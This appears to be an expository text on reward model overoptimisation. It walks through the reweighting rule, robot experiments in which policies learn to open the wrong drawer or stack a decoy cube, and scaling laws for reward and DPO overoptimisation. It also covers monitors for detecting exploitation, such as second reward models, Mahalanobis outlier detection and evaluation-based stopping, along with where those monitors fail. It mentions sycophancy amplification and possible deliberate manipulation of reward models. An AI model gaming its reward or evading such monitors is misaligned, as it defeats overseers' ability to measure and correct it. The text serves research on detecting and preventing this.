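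Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may separate one language model's responses clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public reward models depended on the language model, so a leaderboard that ranks only reward models cannot identify the best one for every language model.

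### Which outcomes become more common

A separate question is what the policy will do more often after training. With a KL penalty, there is an exact answer for the best possible policy. Let p₀(y) be the starting probability of outcome y, p(y) its new probability, r(y) its score and b the weight of the penalty. The planner maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) ).

Because r(y) equals b log e^(r(y)/b), the two sums combine into

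−b Σ p(y) log( p(y) / ( p₀(y) e^(r(y)/b) ) ).

Let Z be the total of p₀(y) e^(r(y)/b) over all outcomes, and let p*(y) = p₀(y) e^(r(y)/b) / Z, so that these new probabilities add up to 1. The objective then becomes

b log Z − b KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best policy. It gives each outcome its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/b), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

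In an invented example, a robot has to open one of several drawers, and b is 0.25:

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | e^(score/b) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 24.5 | 4.17 | 49% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 20.1 | 2.81 | 33% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.54 | 18% |

The reward model correctly scores successes highest, yet after optimisation the robot opens the wrong drawer more than twice as often as before. Most of the starting policy's attempts achieve nothing and score 0.20, and optimisation replaces them with any behaviour that scores higher, including opening the wrong drawer.

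As the penalty weakens, an outcome becomes more common while its average score is above the policy's current average. In the example, the policy's average starts at 0.38 and a wrong drawer scores 0.75, so wrong drawers become more common at first. They peak at about 35% when b is near 0.16, where the policy's average reaches 0.75. Successes then displace them, and they are below 1% at b = 0.01. If the scores for success and wrong drawer were swapped, the success rate would rise from 17% to 44% and then fall below 1%, the usual pattern of reward overoptimisation. Real outcomes of one type don't all receive the same score, so under strong optimisation the result depends on which type has the highest-scoring examples.

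Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia apply the same rule to language models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Training makes a behaviour, such as agreeing with a mistaken user, more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(score/b) among the starting policy's responses.

### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found this pattern in simulated robots and then on a real one. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open, and an attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled that drawer more than 20 millimetres further without completing the task. The researchers used PPO to train a policy against Robometer, a reward model that takes eight camera frames and the instruction and outputs a probability of success. They did five runs of 5,040 attempts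 each. As a control, they trained the same policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, the shares that the example above borrows. The table gives the changes after training in percentage points, with 95% intervals. RoboReward-8B is a second published reward model, tested in three runs:

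| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The success rate alone would have hidden the problem, because it rose by more than half under Robometer. The control used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the extra wrong-object failures came from the reward. Three more runs with Robometer and three more with the simulator's measure gave similar results.

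The usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem either. Luo and colleagues used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Chance gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. But it was 0.914 against the 352 other failures and only 0.539 against the 72 wrong-object failures. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

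0.83 × 0.914 + 0.17 × 0.539 = 0.850.

So few of the negatives were wrong-object failures that Robometer could have had a high overall AUROC even if it distinguished them from successes no better than chance, or worse. In a second version of the drawer task, it scored wrong-object failures above successes in most comparisons (AUROC 0.372), but its overall AUROC was 0.813.

Luo and colleagues traced the error by rescoring recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, scores fell to almost zero, so Robometer does use the instruction. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one (0.75 against 0.60). The scores reflected whether an attempt opened a drawer, but not whether it opened the drawer named in the instruction.

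### Predictions before training

The reweighting rule explains the result. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the rule should make both successes and wrong-object failures more common. In a version of the task that started from another policy, Luo and colleagues compared the same test scenes before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had been failures of other kinds became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

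They also reweighted the starting attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predicted sizes were much less accurate for a reward that already separated the outcomes well. For that reward, the rule predicted 33 points more success, but training achieved 16. Real training does not reach the best possible policy, and it can produce movements that the starting policy never made. The predicted direction of change is therefore more reliable than the predicted size.

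Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions for a second task before training, because a prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by position, not colour. Learning to favour one position would therefore replace stacks of one cube with stacks of the other, so the comparison that mattered was between red-cube stacks and decoy-cube stacks.

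With the target in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, Robometer scored wrong stacks 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on these scores would increase wrong stacks, which rose from 20% to 69%. Training on the simulator's record of success instead eliminated them. When the researchers swapped the cubes, they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The same happened in a third test that mixed nearly red and blue decoys.

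These tests also show how the check can go wrong. After the swap, wrong stacks still averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 for all attempts, so comparing the two, as in the drawer task, would have raised a false alarm. The correct comparison was with target stacks, which averaged 0.73. In the third test, applying the rule to each decoy colour separately would have predicted more wrong stacks with the nearly red decoy. Luo and colleagues predicted correctly because they accounted for the policy choosing the same position with both colours. Someone using the check needs to study the policy enough to know which outcomes it can substitute for another.

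In a different set of drawer experiments, training went far enough for success to fall. The policy generated its movements from a sequence of random numbers and could choose only among 24 fixed sequences, so training could concentrate on those that scored highest. In one run against Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Across 26 such settings on both tasks, the rule's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes, although the predictions used the score gain that training had reached.

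Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained drawer policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each training reward. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure and 24.2% after training on Robometer. The last two rates differ by 14 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25). All three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three controls. On videos of the starting policy's real trials, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 overall, so the check would also have detected the problem with real camera images.

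### Removing the unearned score

Wrong-object failures had risen at each checkpoint, and gentler training only slowed the rise. ("Keeping plans where the model is reliable" covers KL penalties as a safeguard.) Luo and colleagues instead changed the reward model's input. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the eight frames again and scored them with Robometer. An attempt that only opened the upper drawer then looks like one in which no drawer moved.

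On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes stayed close to their old score. The check therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, the drawer policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

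Two controls help show why it worked. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back left the problem in place, so the second rendering did not cause the improvement. Giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than a millimetre made the drawer policy worse, reducing successes from 88 to 25 of 512. Of the 88 initial successes, 85 had nudged another drawer, and this rule would have given all 85 zero reward.

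The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore an earlier state. It also addresses only one kind of error. It would not help if the robot broke the correct drawer by pulling too hard, and it could cause the reward model to make errors on tasks that require moving an unnamed object out of the way.

### The check step by step

The check needs a starting policy, a candidate reward model and a list of outcome types.

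1. Run the starting policy once on a set of test situations. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a named type of failure or another failure. A simulator can do this automatically, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward model.
4. For each named failure, compare its average score with the average of the attempts it could replace. This may mean all attempts, as in the drawer task, or only some, as in stacking.
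5. If the failure's average is higher, expect optimisation to make it more common, and change the reward before training.

In all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, the check correctly predicted whether the learned reward would produce more wrong-object failures than the true reward. It predicted an increase in five studies and no increase in the other four. Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. The studies cover only two tasks and one type of failure, so how often the check misses a problem elsewhere is unknown.

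Step 2 works only for failures that someone has thought of in advance. If Luo and colleagues had not separated wrong-object failures from the rest, they would have seen only that failures in the drawer data scored low on average. One way to find types of failure that were missed is to watch the highest-scoring failed attempts and look for what they have in common.

Even that can miss a failure that the starting policy almost never produces. A failure with a probability of 0.1% per attempt has a 60% chance of not appearing in 512 attempts. If the invented drawer example had such a failure and it scored 1.0, it would make up about 20% of the optimised policy's attempts at b = 0.05.

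## Reward models under stronger optimisation

Engineers strengthen the optimisation in steps to find failures that the starting policy almost never produces. At each step they score the outputs with a judge that the planner has never optimised against, such as a panel of people, a second reward model or a set of tests with known answers. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the judge's score falls, the policy is overoptimised. The step where the judge's score is highest shows how far this planner can optimise against this reward model before the judge's score starts to fall.

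For best-of-n sampling, the steps are values of n, and one pool of N responses per prompt covers all of them. Suppose the engineer ranks the pool by the reward model's score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. The response with rank i wins a random draw of n if it is in the draw and the other n − 1 responses all rank below it. The probability of this is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the judge's scores by these probabilities gives the expected result for any n. In a pool of four with n = 2, the weights from the lowest rank to the highest are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

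The earlier formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a similar argument. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the starting policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n it has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of log u is −1/n. (Tied scores make the true divergence smaller.) In reinforcement learning, the steps are saved copies of the policy, and the engineer estimates each one's KL divergence from a sample of its responses.

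### A gold model in place of people

Human judgements at every step are expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead. This gold model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from earlier work on human preferences, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each one, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

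With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves described the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how soon the gain turns into a loss. Both depend on the reward model. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of the best-of-n curve is 1 − 0.4d, so the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, with a value of 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. A d of 2.5 corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples.

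| Samples | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The first 16 samples give 79% of the maximum gain. The decline after the peak is slow, so it is hard to confirm with human judgements. If individual scores vary as much as the starting policy's, an engineer needs about 2,000 judgements at n = 1,000 and another 2,000 at n = 60,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

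The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats. If β were 10% lower, the peak would move to 35 nats, so a small error in fitting the curve can shift the predicted peak a long way. The error would have little effect on the gain in this example, because a policy at 35 nats would still have 95% of the maximum. The curve cannot be accurate close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

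Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trial and error, which is normally a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, before they ran the experiment with 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across sizes, and only β fell as the reward model grew.

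More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times did not help. There was weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs were equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data. Wen and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models can lead to different policies, but the reward models in this experiment probably had similar kinds of flaws because they shared an architecture and a source of labels.

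Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimise sooner, though they tested only two sizes. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold reward. Both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different planners. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, so a safe KL limit for one method does not apply to the other. A policy can also move a long way in directions that affect neither the gold score nor the reward model's score. When they plotted the gold score against the reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike,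 although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

The result about KL penalties is perhaps the most surprising. In runs with penalties of different strengths, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the reward model's score at any given distance, but without a measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the scores widened. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings. ("Keeping plans where the model is reliable" returns to these penalties.)

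By the shrinkage formula given earlier, independent, normally distributed errors slow the rise of the gold reward but cannot explain why it eventually falls. Gao and colleagues link this kind of shortfall to α, and attribute the fall, and most of β, to responses moving outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the recorded data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when longer answers are no longer better.

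### Preference training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices without first fitting a reward model. Its starting point is the reweighting rule from the previous section. Solved for the score of a response x, the rule becomes

score = b log( p(x) / p₀(x) ) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. The language model's own probabilities therefore give a score for every response, and DPO adjusts the probabilities until these scores fit the recorded choices.

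DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but overoptimisation still occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which penalise errors in the fit differently, and tried seven values of b for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate was used in place of the gold reward. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When b allowed the policy to move far, performance was often best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

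The decline began almost at once in the smallest model (1 billion parameters), while the largest (6.9 billion) showed little or none under IPO. With a penalty on length, the win rate still rose and then fell. Accuracy was again a poor predictor of win rate. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and how well the implied scores ranked held-out pairs.

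The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiments therefore support a rise followed by a fall more strongly than they support either formula.

### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

An engineer planning to collect preferences needs to know how much more optimisation extra comparisons will allow. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL budget, whichever is smaller.

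In their theoretical model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. If the dataset has M comparisons and the policy may move by K nats, the average gain in gold reward is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

If a reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, shifting the distribution by a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), however much data there is. This follows because the increase is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0, and that bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ.

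The number of comparisons, M, limits the average reward the policy can reach, however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The policy has no information about the others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. On average, the highest of that many normally distributed rewards is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

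Aouad and colleagues also prove that the bound can be achieved to within a factor of about √2 when K and M are large, by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses to find their full order and then picking the best relevant one. A similar result holds when the labels are noisy.

The two limits meet when the KL budget K is about log(pM), where pM is the effective number of comparisons for a prompt. Beyond that point, a larger budget brings no further gain without more data. Doubling the usable budget requires squaring the effective number of comparisons, because 2 log(pM) = log((pM)²). With 1,000 effective comparisons, the usable budget is about 6.9 nats, and raising it to 13.8 nats requires 1,000,000 comparisons. This increases the gain by only 41%, since the gain grows with the square root of the budget. Doubling the gain would require four times the original budget, and therefore a trillion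 effective comparisons.

The fraction p idealises how well a comparison on one prompt informs choices on another, and nobody can measure it directly from a dataset. The law is therefore more useful for judging how returns diminish than for setting a KL limit. It also describes a reward model that makes the best possible use of its data. With such a model, the gold reward would level off beyond the usable budget but not fall. With a real reward model it can fall, so engineers still have to measure the decline.

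Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on M. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. On 128 new prompts, they ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples and took the highest gold reward along each curve. They then fitted a straight line in √(log M), and three alternatives, to the peaks for ten values of M.

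For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, the line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%. Over this range √(log M) only goes from 2.5 to 3.6, so its curve is nearly indistinguishable from that of log M. For the larger reward models, paired tests on noise-free labels did favour √(log M). When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fits were slightly worse but the pattern remained.

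The data therefore clearly show strongly diminishing returns, but they give weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues got similar results when they replaced best-of-n with the reweighting rule, applied to responses from the starting policy. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, which could find responses that the starting policy would almost never give.

### When the gold model is wrong too

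A gold model makes thousands of measurements practical, but it is itself a reward model fitted to human judgements, so these experiments can't detect any difference between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

The error probably makes the results too optimistic, because a reward model trained on the gold model's labels also learns its flaws. Suppose that both models overrate padded answers, and that people rate responses 0.2d lower than the gold model does on average. The earlier curve, d(1 − 0.2d), then becomes d(0.8 − 0.2d) for people. The gold reward still peaks at about 1,400 samples, but people's ratings peak at d = 2, or about 150 samples. An engineer who relied on the gold model to choose the number of samples would use almost ten times too many.

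Optimisation can also take the policy outside the range the gold model was trained on, where the gold model's scores are least reliable. The policies in these studies may also have been too weak to exploit a reward model in some ways. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

A gold-model experiment is therefore most useful for comparing reward models or planners and for learning the typical shape of the curve. To set a limit on optimisation for a particular product, engineers need human judgements or real outcomes at several points along the curve, including some beyond the apparent peak.

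### A second reward model that disagrees

These curves come from finished experiments. During a training run, engineers need a signal that takes little enough compute to check regularly. One option is to score samples from each saved policy with a second reward model. To compare the two models' scores, engineers can express each as a gain over the starting policy, in units of the standard deviation of the starting policy's scores.

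If the second score stalls or falls over several checkpoints while the first keeps rising, that is a better warning than a growing gap between the scores. The optimizer's curse widens the gap even while the policy is still improving, as happened in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

Their experiments use real training runs but test this signal only with a second reward model that is correct by definition, so they give no error rates for an ordinary one. What an ordinary second model misses depends on which errors it shares with the first. In the drawer experiments, training on either of two published reward models made the robot open the wrong drawer more often, so each model might well have approved the policy trained on the other. A second reward model trained on different comparisons, and preferably starting from a different base model, should share fewer errors. An engineer can estimate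 its error rates by having people compare pairs of checkpoints from a few past runs and checking how often the model agrees with their judgements.

The optimizer's curse also applies once engineers use the second model to choose between checkpoints, so the final estimate should be based on new responses, rated by people if possible.

### Outliers in the reward model's representation

Another signal is how unusual a reward model's internal representation of a response is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model designed for this purpose. InfoRM compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers and calculates the score from these alone. Its training favours correct predictions of people's choices and penalises any other information that the numbers retain about the response. This is meant to discard features,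 such as length, that do not matter in themselves.

The detector runs InfoRM on responses from the starting policy and records the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations. For a new response with representation s, it calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a response's representation is from the mean, relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the representation has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that is 0.5 from the mean in both has D² = 0.5² + 5² = 25.25, 25 of which comes from the second number, which usually varies less.

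If the starting policy's representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. When each representation has two numbers, only 1% of ordinary responses exceed 9.2, so the detector would flag this one. The share of responses it flags is the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP). The MOP should be about 1% at the start of training, and a rise would suggest overoptimisation.

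Miao and colleagues tested the detector on real PPO runs with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as exploiting the reward model if it was highly repetitive, needlessly cautious or largely off topic. These responses lay much further from the starting distribution than the others. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. In one experiment, using MOP to decide when to stop a run led to a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty. That run optimised a standard reward model, so InfoRM acted as an independent monitor.

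The study shows the separation in plots but doesn't report how often the detector misses a bad response or flags a good one. Those rates matter most early in training, when bad responses are rare. Suppose the detector catches 90% of bad responses and flags 1% of good ones. About half of its flags are wrong if 1% of responses are bad, but fewer than 3% are wrong if 30% of responses are bad. A rising share of flagged responses is therefore better evidence than any single flag. The detector may also flag more than the nominal 1% of ordinary responses, because Miao and colleagues first remove the starting policy's most unusual responses to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution.

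The detector measures distance from the starting policy rather than quality, so it could also flag a policy that has learned to answer in a new and better way. It could miss a bad behaviour that was already common, such as opening the wrong drawer in the robot experiments. The GPT-4 labels covered only three well-known kinds of failure, so they don't test the detector on others.

The method also depends on InfoRM's compressed representation. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model did not reliably correspond to bad responses. They also used the distance as a penalty during training, which lowered MOP. That drop alone is weak evidence, because the policy was optimising against the detector, but win rates judged by GPT-4 also improved.

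### Stopping a run when evaluations get worse

The most direct signal is the policy's score on the tasks it is meant to do. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for cloud platforms that run many training jobs. The platform evaluates each policy at regular intervals, stops the run after two consecutive drops in the score and keeps the best saved version.

They tested the rule on simulated training curves, not on real language models. In the main test, 80% of the jobs were reinforcement learning against a reward model. In about 60% of those, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the others it kept rising, with some noise. The remaining jobs were simpler kinds of fine-tuning. The table compares EvalStop with two other rules:

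| Rule | Overoptimised runs stopped | Other jobs stopped | Stops that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two drops in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Stop every reinforcement learning run halfway | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

Training loss was a poor signal because the simulated loss levelled off at similar points in both kinds of run. The false alarm rates in the table make all three rules look slightly better than they are. The last rule stops every healthy reinforcement learning run, so its 64.5% rate must also include the simpler jobs, which it never stops. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, EvalStop's rate works out at about 2.3%, which is still low.

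That rate depends heavily on the simulated healthy runs continuing to improve. If a real run has levelled off and only independent noise moves its score, there is a 52% chance of two consecutive drops within six evaluations and a 97% chance within 20. Stopping such a run may do little harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that the policy had exploited the reward model. Zhang and colleagues varied the noise and found that at least 91% of stops were still correct at moderate levels, but they used the same two kinds of curve.

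The rule can also react late. With the standard setting of one evaluation per 15% of the run, a policy that peaks at 65% will typically show its second drop at 90%. On average the rule saved 9.9% of the planned computing time. Evaluating after every 5% raised the saving to 24%, and evaluating after every 30% reduced it to less than 1%. More frequent evaluation also gives noise more chances to cause a false stop, so an engineer could require the total drop to exceed the known noise in the score.

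Before relying on the stopping rule, an engineer can replay it on the saved evaluation scores of past runs that continued to the end, and count how often it would have stopped a run whose scores later recovered. Human ratings of the first and last checkpoints of these past runs can also reveal declines that the evaluation missed.

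## World models under longer planning

To test a world model under stronger optimisation, engineers let the planner search for longer and carry out the plans it finds. The planner can either spend more iterations on plans of the same length or plan further ahead. Extra iterations can turn a working plan into a failing one, but planning further ahead sometimes fixes failures that the model didn't cause.

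### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian and colleagues varied the number of iterations the CEM planner runs, using released latent world models. These models compress each camera image into a set of numbers (the latent state) and predict how those numbers change. The predicted cost of a plan is the distance between its predicted final latent state and the latent state of a goal image. Each prediction covers a block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks. The planner scores 300 plans in each of 30 iterations and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost.

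Benchmarks normally execute only the plan from the last iteration. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every iteration, always from the same starting state in a simulator. They calculated its true cost, which is the same distance measured from the image the simulator produced.

The clearest decline came from the model DINO-WM on Wall, a task in which an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost rose after iteration 11. To see why, the researchers executed 50 candidates from single iterations. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so the planner was by then selecting mostly on the model's errors.

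Picking the best of 30 iterations after the fact could produce a peak by luck, but a stopping iteration chosen on separate problems also scored 0.56 on the test problems. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, a model called LeWM showed a much smaller decline, from 0.68 to 0.64, and the separately chosen iteration again matched the peak. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, success fell from 0.80 to 0.77, but the separately chosen iteration did no better than the last one, so the decline may be chance.

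Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems solved by the plan from at least one iteration that the final plan fails. The name is an analogy with images altered to fool a classifier. On Wall, 122 problems were solved at one or more iterations, and the final plan failed on 64 of these, a rate of 52%. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six. The seven include both CEM and MPPI planners and all three world models in the study.

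This rate can be high even if the search never gets worse. Suppose that each iteration's plan succeeded with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Nearly every problem would be solved at some point, and the final plan would fail on 40% of them, even though the success rate stayed at about 60% throughout. On Cube, the final plan failed on 25 problems that an earlier plan had solved, but the total number solved was only about eight below its peak. An engineer should therefore look at the success curve as well as this rate.

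The test needs no training, and Tian and colleagues suggest trying it on about 50 problems first. Executing all 30 plans for each problem would take 1,500 runs, which is easy in a simulator but not on a robot. Executing only the plans from iterations 3, 10 and 30 would take 150 runs and could still reveal a decline as large as the one on Wall, but it would not measure a mild loss precisely. If 40 of the 50 problems have a successful plan and the final plan fails on six of those 40, the loss rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 29%.

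### Failing plans that look normal

One remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range in the training data. On Wall, this lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised final success from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, the rate stayed at 16% and success fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been out of range, so the failing plans there mostly combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. Clipping single actions cannot exclude such sequences. On TwoRoom, clipping nearly eliminated the losses but lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70.

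Clipping helped on Wall because of a fault in the data. In the recorded images the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts half the true change in position for each action, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's validation error looked normal. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell to 5% and success rose to 0.82. With the same fine-tuning on the original positions, success reached only 0.42 in a smaller test.

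Four of the seven combinations with high rates use Wall, so the largest losses may be due more to that task's data than to planners in general. The other three, at 16%, 17% and 47%, come from Cube and from Reacher, where joint torques drive an arm. Tian and colleagues report no such fault in those tasks.

They also tested whether anyone could spot a failing plan before executing it. They took the problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and checked how well various scores separated later plans that still worked from later plans that failed. The table gives the AUROC of each score (chance is 0.5):

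| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last predicted state to the nearest training state | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of planned actions out of range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The first three scores use only the predicted future, which the planner has optimised for 30 iterations to look like reaching the goal. In the model, a failing plan therefore ends in an ordinary state close to the goal. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image is, and on Cube 95% did. The last two scores use the actions, which helps a little on Wall, where the exploit requires large actions.

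### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues repair the planner by checking each plan against the states the world model predicts for it. They train a small network on recorded data to estimate the agent's action between two consecutive latent states. The world model predicts the states that would follow from a proposed plan, and the small network estimates the actions from those states. They penalise the plan if the estimated actions differ from the planned ones.

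Two states that are five actions apart do not determine all five actions. An agent that steps left and then up ends in the same place as one that steps up and then left. On TwoRoom, a network that had to recover the single actions did no better than guessing their average (R² = −0.04), while a network that had to recover only their sum was nearly perfect (R² = 0.96). The check therefore compares sums. Let g be the small network, ẑₜ the predicted state at the start of block t, and sₜ the sum of the planned actions in that block. The mismatch of a plan with H blocks is

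r = (1/H) Σₜ ‖ g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − sₜ ‖²,

and the planner now minimises

ĉ + β × (σ(ĉ) / σ(r)) × r,

where ĉ is the predicted cost, σ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current iteration, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

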